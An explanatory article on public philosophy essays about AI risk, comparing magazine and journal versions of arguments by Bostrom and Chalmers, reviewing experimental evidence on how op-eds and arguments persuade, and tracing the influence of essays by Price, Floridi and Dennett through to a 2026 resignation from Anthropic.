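# Public philosophy essays as a route to influence on AI risk

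## What a public philosophy essay is and how it differs from a journal article

Public philosophy is philosophical work addressed to general readers, not only to other specialists. Philosophers do it in essays, newspaper columns, talks, podcasts and advice to governments. Since the early 2010s, some have used magazines and newspapers to argue about AI risk, the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. The most serious form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Other philosophers have argued in the same magazines that the fear is misplaced. Most people on both sides also write for academic journals, but different people handle a magazine essay before publication, which affects how far readers can rely on it.

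The term "public philosophy" covers many kinds of work. According to *The Variety and Value of Public Philosophy*, on the news site Daily Nous, the Public Philosophy Network counts hospital ethics consulting, prison teaching and internet memes. In a 2018 piece on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, David V. Johnson, a journalist and former academic philosopher, argued for a narrower idea of public philosophy as philosophy that informs civic debate. Essays on AI risk fit that definition, but an essay on why 92 heads in a row is no surprise in coin tosses does not, although it had won a public philosophy prize.

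Much of the writing on AI has appeared in a few places. Aeon is an online magazine of long essays on philosophy, science and culture. Richard Fisher, a senior editor there, says on its site that he works mostly with academics, expert professionals and book authors. Boston Review is a non-profit magazine of politics and ideas, and its full text has been free online for more than twenty years, according to Literary Hub's *Interview with a Journal*. The Stone was the New York Times's philosophy column and ran for over a decade, according to Liberties' *Is a Public Philosophy Still Possible?* Its pieces were close to op-eds, which are short signed opinion articles by writers who need not be on a newspaper's staff. Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and Prospect is a British monthly on politics and ideas.

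### Two routes into print

A journal article normally starts as a finished manuscript that nobody commissioned. The author sends it to a journal, where an editor either rejects it at once or passes it to a few other specialists, usually anonymous. They report on whether the argument works and whether the author has dealt with what others have written. The author revises, perhaps more than once, and the editor decides whether to publish. This process, called peer review, can be very slow. In the comments on Daily Nous' *How Should Departments Credit Faculty for Public Philosophy?*, Chris Surprenant, a philosopher who has moved towards public-facing work, complained that elite journals take years to publish. The finished article has notes and a list of references. Unless the journal makes it open access, readers without a university library usually have to pay for it.

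Magazine editors get involved much earlier. Boston Review takes either a full draft of 2,000 to 6,000 words or a one-page pitch that gives the writer's answer as well as the question. It doesn't accept op-eds, anything written by an AI, or anything already published, including in blogs and newsletters. An older copy of its guidelines, on Market List, set a two-week target for a first reply but warned that it could take much longer. Aeon wants a pitch rather than a completed draft, for essays of 2,500 to 5,000 words, according to BRYME, a directory for writers. BRYME listed Aeon as closed to pitches in August 2026.

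When Psyche, Aeon's sister magazine, accepts a pitch for a first-person essay, it gives the writer a contract with a word length, a fee and a due date for the draft, according to its brief for writers (Psyche, 2025). A commissioning editor handles the piece, and a second senior editor reads the first or second draft and helps guide the restructuring. The writer keeps a record of sources for fact-checking. Aeon also offers authors an editor, a fact-checker and £600 in a call for mathematicians that the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2025) posted. A year earlier, the fee was $500 for an academic and $1,800 for a journalist, according to the editor Pamela Weintraub (2024).

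Public philosophy essays are also checked before publication. One of Johnson's contributors at Al Jazeera America, where he was an opinion editor, compared the rounds of revision to peer review, even for pieces of about a thousand words with hyperlinks instead of endnotes. But the checks differ in kind, since a fact-checker confirms that a figure matches its source, while a referee who works on the same problem judges whether the conclusion follows and whether someone has already refuted it. Editors at popular magazines also ask a question that referees seldom do, which Johnson phrases as "Why now?" When a magazine collects sources but doesn't print them, readers can't trace the claims as the fact-checker can.

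### One argument, twice

The difference is easiest to see by comparing two versions of one argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in the November 2019 issue of the journal Global Policy. It has 55 notes, and Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees. He was writing it in 2018, since the text places the atomic bombings of Japan seventy-three years earlier. In February 2021 Aeon ran a version about a sixth as long, *How vulnerable is the world?*, by Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe. Both are free to read.

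Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (good) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is "easy nukes". If anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery, the small fraction of people he calls the apocalyptic residual would have used such bombs to destroy one city after another. His hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. If it does, he argues, civilisation would need both far stronger policing and far stronger global governance for general protection, because either one alone would deal with only some kinds of black ball.

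| In the journal paper | In the Aeon essay |
|---|---|
| The urn, "easy nukes", and two further scenarios: a nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker, and much worse global warming | Stay |
| Exact statement of the hypothesis: at some point technology makes devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition" | Gone; an informal version stays |
| Definition of that condition: weak preventive policing, weak global governance, and a wide spread of human motives | Gone as a definition; the ingredients turn up separately |
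| Threshold for "devastation": 15 per cent of the world's people dead, or world output down by more than half for over a decade | Gone |
| Separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe | Gone |
| A further type of black ball, whose danger nobody sees until it is too late | Gone |
| Differential technological development: slow the dangerous technologies, speed up the protective ones | Gone as a principle; some controls on biotechnology stay |
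| Caveat that the truth of the hypothesis is an open question | Stays, almost word for word |
| Dangers of the cure: despots safe from revolt, one ideology imposed on everyone, a world government with a single point of failure | Stay |
| Warning that people under constant watch would grow guarded and bland | Gone |
| Refusal to give an overall verdict on surveillance and world government | Stays |
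| Limits on the conclusion: it supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, and to solve the gravest international problems | Gone |

The essay keeps the frightening scenes and the most important hedges, and it presents the objections to total surveillance fairly. It is less precise than the journal article, and in places this changes what a reader would understand the claim to be.

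In Bostrom's paper, a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilisation that invents it. The Aeon essay omits "or by default". The whole policy argument depends on those words, since better institutions might let a civilisation survive a technology that would destroy it only by default. The essay also omits the paper's threshold for destruction. Bostrom deliberately set it well below extinction, because he wanted to know what would justify drastic measures, and a regional nuclear holocaust might be enough. An Aeon reader who sees only that civilisation is "destroyed" or "devastated" could easily think the essay is about human extinction.

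The reasoning also differs in one place. Both texts hold that halving the apocalyptic residual would not halve the danger. In the paper, this rests on uncertainty about how many people would have to use a new technology destructively to bring civilisation down. The number might be one, ten or a thousand, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of people willing to do it then helps only if the number needed lies between half the original number and all of it. A factor of two is 0.30 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30), so the chance is 0.30/3, or 10 per cent, over a range of three orders of magnitude, and 5 per cent over six. Bostrom gives both figures but doesn't show the calculation.

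The essay gives a shorter reason, which is that in many "easy nukes" scenarios a lone individual could devastate civilisation. But in the paper's version of that scenario, one bomber destroys one city, and civilisation falls because hundreds of people do the same. The essay's claim can still be right if "easy nukes" means the whole class of scenarios, including engineered plagues, which is how Bostrom and van der Merwe use the term later in the essay. A journal referee might well have asked them to make that meaning explicit.

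Some of the facts also change slightly. The paper describes warming of 3 to 4.5 degrees by 2100 as a typical forecast if nobody takes significant action on emissions, while the essay drops the condition and calls it likely. The paper's figure of 70,000 superpower warheads in 1986 becomes a more cautious "more than 60,000" in the essay. The essay also adds an explanation that effective global governance means a single decision-making entity, which could be a world government, a dominant state or very robust cooperation between states.

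The most telling cut for AI risk was small: the Aeon essay leaves out AI as a danger. In the paper, Bostrom lists AI among the possible sources of a black ball, and in a note he describes a race to build machine superintelligence. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. The essay mentions AI only once, as a tool for monitoring the officials who run the surveillance. Somebody who read only the essay would not know that Bostrom thought the framework applied to AI.

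### One text in four places

Magazines sometimes publish academic work nearly in full. On 28 November 2022 David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, gave a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, about whether large language models (the systems behind chatbots) could be conscious. He also put it on the preprint server arXiv as a paper, *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023). Boston Review published it as an essay on 9 August 2023, with a note that it was the talk with minor additions and subtractions. The Slovak journal Filozofia later published a translation, *Mohol by byť veľký jazykový model (LLM) vedomý?* (2025).

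The argument is as orderly as one in a journal article. Chalmers asks anyone who thinks that language models are conscious to name a feature, show that the models have it, and show that any system with it is probably conscious. He asks anyone who denies it to name a feature that the models lack and that a system probably needs to be conscious. He considers four candidates for the first kind of feature, such as the models' own reports and their general intelligence, and six for the second, including biology, senses and a model of the world. He finds no strong evidence that the models of the time were conscious, but some limited reason to take the idea seriously.

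All of that is in the magazine. Its wording is more exact at one point, where the feature sought is one that "some" language models have. The preprint just has "large language models". The preprint adds numbered footnotes, one of which cites an essay in Noema, so magazines and scholarship borrow from each other. Filozofia adds an abstract, keywords and author-date references. These help readers check claims but don't improve the reasoning. In a case like this, publication in a magazine or a journal is a poor guide to a text's content.

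### Whether an essay counts as research

Universities have still mostly judged work by its venue. Adam Hosein (2017), in *Taking Public Philosophy Seriously*, complained that public work counts at most as "service", which carries the least weight when departments hire or decide on tenure (a permanent post). A month later, the board of the American Philosophical Association (2017) approved a non-binding statement that encourages universities to develop standards for judging public philosophy and to reward it in decisions on promotion, tenure and salary. Peer-reviewed publications "remain central to the profession", according to the statement, and public work has evident value as service, but the association also urges universities to consider whether some of it belongs under research or teaching.

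Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, tried to turn this into rules that a department could apply. His draft policy, *How to Count Public Philosophy in Faculty Evaluation Files* (2021), written with input from four colleagues, lets an essay count as research if it amounts to "substantial knowledge creation", and as service or teaching if it summarises other people's work. Public philosophy could fill no more than half of anyone's research quota, so a philosopher expected to publish two articles in two years would still have to write one for specialists. The limit would not apply to books for general readers that also change an academic field, such as Kate Manne's *Down Girl*. Because most public work is not peer reviewed, the department would have to judge its quality itself, along with its venue, contribution to knowledge, reach and impact. Schwitzgebel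 warned that the department might never adopt the draft.

By this test, the Aeon version of the vulnerable world argument looks like service, since nearly everything in it was already in the journal version. There is a good case for counting all four versions of Chalmers's essay as research.

Nicholas Tampio, commenting on the draft, wanted only specialist publications to count, because he thought professors have to earn their platforms. Schwitzgebel agreed that they do, but replied that if two philosophers have identical technical records, the one who also has a great public record is the stronger hire. On Daily Nous, where other commenters doubted the rigour of public essays, Kaila Draper's main worry was that the better newspapers and magazines favour people who are already prestigious, so credit for writing there would deepen an existing bias in philosophy. Kenny Easwaran answered that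 prestige varies less among colleagues in a single department, and Draper partly conceded. But she also suspected that the essays with the most readers are often the worst, and would have left reach and impact out of the evaluation.

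## How many people essays reach and how far they persuade

There seems to be no reliable public count of how many people read a particular essay in Aeon, Boston Review or Noema. A magazine's audience figures cover the whole site and usually count visits, not people who finished an essay. Readership of philosophy journals is just as hard to measure. A download may come from a student who reads only the abstract, and citations leave out readers who never wrote about the article. A free essay for general readers probably has a much larger audience than a typical journal article, but nobody can reliably say how much larger.

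Newspapers publish better figures. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) started from the New York Times's 2014 circulation of about 2.13 million in print and online. The study's own survey found that 95 per cent of readers look at the opinion section. The researchers guessed that at most a quarter of them read any one op-ed, which gives about 507,000 readers (2.13 million × 0.95 × 0.25). The same method gives about 552,000 for the Wall Street Journal and 54,000 for Newsweek. All these estimates depend on the guess of a quarter, and the circulation figures are now twelve years old.

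### What five op-eds did to their readers

Coppock, a political scientist at Yale, and his co-authors Ekins and Kirby mainly wanted to know whether op-eds change minds. They used five real op-eds, all taking libertarian positions. One opposed giving the railway company Amtrak more money from general taxes, one supported a flat income tax, one supported vouchers in place of government-run health care for veterans, one defended Wall Street, and one criticised "alarmist" claims about the climate. Four came from writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the fifth from Senator Rand Paul. Ekins and Kirby worked at Cato, which paid the participants but agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found.

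The researchers recruited 3,571 people on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small tasks for pay. Each person was randomly assigned to read one of five op-eds or nothing, and then answered questions on all five subjects. The researchers asked again after 10 and 30 days. They also emailed 32,498 journalists, congressional staff, academics, financiers and other professionals, of whom 2,181 took part. For these "elites", the researchers used four of the op-eds, leaving out the one on climate, and followed up once, after 10 days.

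The op-eds changed opinion on their own subjects but hardly at all on others. The average effect was 0.52 standard deviations online and 0.28 among the elites, according to *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which corrects ten errors in the published paper without changing its conclusions. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means the average reader of an op-ed agrees with it more than about 70 per cent of non-readers do, compared with 50 per cent if it had no effect.

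Coppock and colleagues also estimated how many percentage points the op-eds added to agreement. For each subject, they combined several questions into one score and counted people as agreeing with the op-ed if they scored above the non-readers' median, so half of the non-readers agreed by definition. About 70 per cent of online readers agreed, a gain of 20 points, and the gain among elites was 12 points. This method was not preregistered, and the result depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff that three-quarters of non-readers already pass, the gains fall to 13 and 6 points. Someone just below the cutoff can also cross it after a very small shift in opinion, so counting everyone who crosses it as having changed their mind overstates the effect.

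About half the effect had gone after 10 days. In the online study, which had a second follow-up, the rest held steady until day 30. The researchers suggest that reading an op-ed has a temporary effect by bringing its considerations to mind and a lasting one by teaching people something. Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction, by 0.58 and 0.88 points respectively on a seven-point scale, which is encouraging for anyone writing for readers who start out opposed.

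The researchers estimated the cost of each changed mind by dividing the cost of an op-ed by the number of readers it persuades. In the most optimistic case, a ghostwriter charges $5,000 and 20 per cent of 400,000 readers change their minds, so each changed mind costs 6 cents. If the op-ed instead costs $50,000 (roughly the price of an advertisement of the same size in the New York Times) and 10 per cent of 200,000 readers change their minds, each costs $2.50. The researchers considered 50 cents to $3 a reasonable range.

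### The same sum for an essay on AI risk

Suppose a philosopher whose time is worth $60 an hour spends 80 hours on an essay about AI risk, and the magazine spends $1,200 on editing and fact-checking. The total cost is $6,000. This doesn't include the author's fee, because the fee pays for the same 80 hours. The other figures are harder to estimate, and the magazine's reader numbers below are invented.

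| | People who read to the end | Lasting change | Minds changed | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper op-ed | 400,000 | 10 points (the online effect after half has faded) | 40,000 | $0.15 |
| Magazine essay, hopeful case | 20,000 | 10 points | 2,000 | $3 |
| Magazine essay, poor case | 5,000 | 3 points (the elite effect after fading, halved again for opposing essays and readers who already agree) | 150 | $40 |

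The cost rises more than 250-fold from the top row to the bottom. Readership accounts for a factor of 80 and persuasion for little more than 3. The result therefore depends far more on how many people finish a magazine essay, for which nobody has a figure, than on the persuasive effect that Coppock and colleagues carefully measured. The table also counts every reader equally, so it could undervalue an essay that changes the mind of a senator's adviser.

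Even the lower effects are probably too high, because the participants had the text put in front of them, whereas ordinary readers skip headlines that bore or annoy them. Coppock and colleagues accept that their estimates may be an upper bound for this reason, and because no participant read a reply to the text. They also cite a field experiment in which Gerber and colleagues sent people in Virginia the Washington Post, the Washington Times or no newspaper. Both papers raised support for the Democratic candidate for governor, but there was little sign that they changed what people knew or thought about political events.

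Differences in length and subject also make it harder to apply these results to essays on AI risk. The online participants spent two to four minutes on an op-ed, while an essay of the length Aeon asks for takes 10 to 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Most of the op-eds dealt with ordinary policy, such as taxes and railways, on which many people have only loose opinions. The closest to an essay on AI risk was the physicist Richard Lindzen's climate piece, which resembles essays that dismiss AI catastrophe more than those that warn of it. It had the smallest effect of the five op-eds tested online, 0.28 standard deviations. One op-ed is too few to show that arguments about catastrophe persuade less, but it is a reason not to assume that an essay on AI risk would have the average effect.

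### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of essays on AI extinction often say the essays do harm by persuading people, because readers then stop worrying about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. Nature's editors made this argument in a 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for such distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each group saw five headlines with short lead texts on one subject: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed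 in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

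One result favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third experiment, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which was indistinguishable from zero. Across all groups in that experiment, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones and about equally serious if they happened.

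This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, in which a person who starts to fear extinction stops caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about essays, because five headlines with lead texts contain hardly any argument. A 4,000-word essay arguing that present harms are trivial by comparison might well have a different effect. The ratings also don't measure how people divide limited time, since someone who gives both dangers a nine may have time to write to a member of Congress about only one.

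Lawmakers' time, research money and regulators' attention are scarce, and an experiment on attitudes can't measure them. For that reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, leaves the institutional question open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines one version of the claim, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The causation could easily run the other way, with ChatGPT bringing in the money and the rush to build more such systems making people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did feed the hype, the claim would still need an argument that hype draws attention away from present harms.

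### Whether arguments change what people do

Surveys are a weak test of persuasion because people can say they agree without giving anything up. Schwitzgebel, whose draft policy on public philosophy asks departments to consider an essay's impact, has spent years on a more demanding test. He and his colleagues gave online participants a 10 per cent chance of winning $10 and asked how much of the money they would give to charity if they won. Some had first read a philosophical argument for giving, some a story about a child whom a charity had helped, and some a passage from a school physics book.

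In an early experiment, people who read a philosophical argument for charitable giving donated about $4, the same as people who read about physics, while people who read a story donated about $1 more (Schwitzgebel, *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants*, 2022). Adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) covered the full set of four experiments and found that every story raised donations, as did some of the arguments.

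The first arguments may have been bad, so Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest for a better one, which drew 90 entries. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, written with Kirstan Brodie and Jason Nemirow, reports the tests. In a study of 2,161 people, five of the most promising arguments raised donations by about $1. A second study divided all 90 arguments among 8,982 people, and the most effective ones mentioned children, the specific effects of a gift, or how much good a small sum could do.

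Answering objections did not increase donations. In *what types of argument convince people* (2024), a first look at the same data, Schwitzgebel found average donations of $3.29 after arguments that addressed counterarguments and $3.45 after those that didn't. The gap is small, and he compared twenty features without correcting for multiple comparisons, so it may be chance. A journal referee would insist on answers to objections, but nothing here suggests that they make an argument more persuasive to general readers.

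Other teams have found that argument can persuade. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, asked 975 Americans how much of a possible $100 prize they would give away. Those who read no appeal pledged $35.66 on average. A version of Peter Singer's argument that we must help distant strangers, as we would a child drowning in a pond, raised the average to $41.83, and an emotional appeal with a photograph of one child raised it to $45.51. The difference between the two appeals was not statistically significant, and the argument's effect was barely significant.

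*Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) also found that people gave more after reading a Singer-style argument than after no appeal, and that they gave the most after reading a story. Its oddest result was that readers gave about as much when the figures described a barely useful aid programme as when they described a highly effective one. Readers seem to have been impressed by the figures without understanding what they meant, which should worry anyone who writes about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

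The best evidence of a change in everyday behaviour comes from the campus restaurants of Schwitzgebel's university. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 philosophy students into two groups. One group read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it in class for 50 minutes, and had the option of watching a film, while the other studied charity. Card receipts from 495 students showed that meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent of the first group's purchases of at least $4.99, and stayed at 52 per cent for the second group.

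A follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), included 730 students but had receipts from only 113. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of all their purchases. Among students whose class had not seen the film, it fell from 30 to 25 per cent, which is barely statistically significant.

The charity group in the first study is more relevant to magazine essays than the meat group, because its students read a piece of public philosophy, Singer's "The Singer Solution to World Poverty", from the New York Times Magazine. Singer argues that it is wrong to spend heavily on luxuries when the money could save a life. The students who read and discussed the essay were no more likely than the meat group to call such spending unethical, and were less inclined to say they would avoid it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the essay may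 have annoyed them, or made them see how much they would have to give up.

None of these experiments used an essay on AI risk, and it isn't obvious what everyday behavior such an essay should change. A reader could write to a legislator or change career, but these steps are rarer and harder to count than meals, and they take much more effort or sacrifice than giving up part of a $10 prize.

### The polls of 2026

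Americans are now widely worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reported that 64 per cent of US adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each.

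These figures don't show whether philosophers' warnings of catastrophe over the past decade affected public opinion, because they don't separate people who read the essays from people who didn't. Many respondents have used chatbots themselves, or have heard about AI from employers, news reports and the companies that build it. Somebody who thinks AI is developing too fast may also be thinking of jobs or electricity bills. A question that mentions human survival can prompt a worry that the respondent may seldom have had before.

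Essays also reach too few people to move national opinion much. Coppock and colleagues estimated that even a very successful op-ed reaches about 0.2 per cent of American adults, so if a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. Fifty such op-eds would move it by one point if they shared no readers and drew no replies. The polls also can't show that the philosophers who dismiss AI risk have written badly, since hardly any respondents are likely to have read them either.

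## Whether essays set the agenda on AI risk

An essay that changes few minds can still matter if it gets people talking about a subject they had ignored. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. It is hard to measure because editors choose subjects that readers already care about. If articles and public arguments about immigration both increase in the same week, the articles may have caused the arguments, or some event may have caused both.

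King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading news outlets, most of them small, to publish articles in randomly chosen weeks. In each of 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion, and each planned an article, which could be an opinion piece. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, randomly chose one of them for publication, and counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area.

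About three extra articles raised discussion by 19.4 per cent on the first day, and the effect was gone by the sixth. Over the week, people wrote 13,166 extra posts, which is 62.7 per cent of a normal day's volume but only about 10 per cent of the week's. Opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the side the articles took.

So small publications can set an agenda, at least for a few days. A single essay in Aeon is less likely to do so, because these outlets published together, usually in quiet weeks, and none of the 11 areas was AI. More Twitter posts also don't necessarily lead to legislation. King and colleagues put the effect at about a hundredth of the Twitter activity around a new episode of the television drama *Scandal*.

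Getting people to discuss a subject is also different from changing their views on it. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site, and about 15,000 participants. Whether participants saw true or false news stories had a large effect on what they knew but roughly no effect on their political attitudes or policy preferences. But op-eds, which argue for a conclusion, did change opinions in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues.

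Nobody seems to have randomised essays on AI risk in this way, so the evidence of their influence comes mostly from dates. An essay can't have caused a change that happened before it was published, and although it may have caused a later change, so may many other things.

### Huw Price and the Cambridge centre

On 27 January 2013 the New York Times published *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay by Huw Price, then Bertrand Russell professor of philosophy at Cambridge. Price (2013) described sharing a taxi in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer.

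Price was less pessimistic, but he thought there was cause for concern. He argued that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, which is a product of biological accidents and limits, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal. In his view, people will probably use technology to overcome those limits, either by altering human minds or by building machines that match them, and he saw no good reason to be confident that humans would fare reasonably well afterward.

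Price answered critics who say that machines will never really think by arguing that what matters is what a machine can do. An automated furniture factory that seizes resources people need to survive is dangerous even if it can't write philosophy. He also asked those who expected AI to stall where it would stop. If machines could match a fish or an early mammal, he asked, what did biology do next that no machine could? These are good replies to anyone who is certain that AI is safe. They don't show how likely a catastrophe is, and Price didn't claim that they did.

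The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Price set up with Tallinn and the cosmologist Martin Rees, predates the essay. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's statement of the centre's impact for the 2021 UK research assessment, dates the founding to November 2012, two months before the essay. Price also told Times readers that the three were already working on it. The centre came out of a taxi ride, some introductions and a dinner at Trinity College. Public writing did play an earlier part, since Tallinn has said that he came to the subject through Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essays about AI.

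The Times essay may still have brought the centre attention. CSER reposted the essay's opening on its own site. The thread *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* (2013) appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years. It began with a reader who had found nothing new in the essay but was glad to see the subject reach a mainstream audience. Several contributors complained that commenters on the Times site had missed the point, and one urged the forum's members to post there, because "this is how public perception is shaped". These contributors already agreed with Price, and they thought most of the new readers were unpersuaded.

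Cambridge's impact statement doesn't mention the essay. It credits more than 35 expert workshops, two conferences, written submissions to the European Commission, and a parliamentary group on future generations that a paper by the centre's researchers had recommended. Lord Bird testified that the campaign he led for a Future Generations Bill would not have started without the centre. The university also claims some credit for OpenAI's decision in early 2019 to delay publishing some results. A year earlier, the centre had co-written a report on malicious uses of AI that recommended more caution.

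The essay's absence from the form is weak evidence that it had no influence. The form has a section for "underpinning research" with room for six references, and Cambridge notes that all six of its outputs were peer reviewed. A university that wants a high score has little reason to mention a newspaper essay, even one that helped. Universities also have an incentive to claim as much influence as they can document, and much of the documentation here is testimony from the centre's partners.

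### Luciano Floridi and "true AI"

The same check applies to essays that dismiss AI risk. In May 2016 Aeon published "Should we be afraid of AI?" by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford. He divided the debate into two churches and thought both were wasting everyone's time. "Singularitarians" believe a machine far more intelligent than people is coming and may dominate them. "AItheists" believe computers can never think.

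He argued mainly that an ultraintelligent machine "could" appear only in the sense that nothing in logic forbids it, which is a much weaker claim than when someone who already feels unwell says "I could be ill tomorrow". He considered true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody knew how to begin building it or understood human intelligence well enough to copy it. Machines succeed, he argued, when people rearrange the world to suit them, as they arrange a kitchen around a dishwasher. He wanted readers to worry about what people do with digital technology.

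Floridi's essay followed an agenda that other people had set. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates all issued warnings soon afterwards. Floridi had already made much of his argument in a 2015 newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. The essay also did not get people to drop the subject, which is what success would mean for an essay like his.

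Later in 2016, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered a similar dismissal, by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that people can reasonably worry about superintelligence without thinking it is close. This reply partly answers Floridi too, but he was saying that there was no serious reason to expect true AI at all, not only that it was far off.

That has proved a very poor forecast of what machines would be able to do. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI has since solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The Olympiad models worked from the same problems as the teenage contestants, in ordinary language, so nobody had adapted the task to suit them.

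If "true AI" requires real understanding, no list of achievements will refute Floridi, who argued in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT act successfully without being intelligent. But his claim is then no reason to worry less about the risk, because, as Price argued three years before the Aeon essay, what matters is what the machine does.

### Daniel Dennett and counterfeit people

Daniel Dennett's "The Problem With Counterfeit People" appeared in The Atlantic on 16 May 2023. Dennett, a philosopher of mind who died the following year, began with counterfeit money. Banknotes work because people trust them, so governments punish anyone who forges notes or knowingly passes on forgeries. He warned that AI now lets anyone make fake people, and that others will trust them because humans naturally attribute a mind to whatever talks like a person. He argued that citizens who can't tell who is real can't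 trust one another or give informed consent to being governed.

Dennett wanted governments to outlaw making counterfeit people and passing them on, with heavy penalties for companies and their executives. He also wanted AI developers to build in something like a watermark, similar to the marks that let scanners and copiers recognise banknotes.

Proposals to stop AI from passing as human predate Dennett's essay. The computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a "Turing Red Flag" law in 2016 to stop machines from being mistaken for people. In 2018, California passed a law, in force from July 2019, against bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, would have required developers to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI, unless it was obvious. Two committees of the European Parliament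 approved their own version of the Act five days before Dennett's essay came out.

Dennett added the comparison with forgery and a much harsher remedy. Neither California nor the EU made it a crime to build a system that can pass for human. The historian Yuval Noah Harari took up the comparison. At a United Nations conference in July 2023 he called for prison sentences for those who make fake humans, and in his 2024 book *Nexus* he credits Dennett with the analogy. Harari had also influenced Dennett, who quotes in his essay an article Harari wrote for The Economist in April 2023. The phrase "counterfeit people" doesn't appear in the EU's 2024 AI Act. Dennett gave other popular writers a memorable way to argue for a rule that legislators were already drafting.

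### Autumn 2026

The debate of September 2026 began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon called the safety work at Anthropic and at OpenAI, his previous employer, inadequate rather than fake. He wrote that researchers see the danger but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.

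The resignation post had more than 100 million views within days, according to *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, but no philosophy essay has come near that number. Writers who disagree about AI credited the resignation with what followed. Franzen wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that it largely sparked the new round of warnings. The technology investor David Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" it, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

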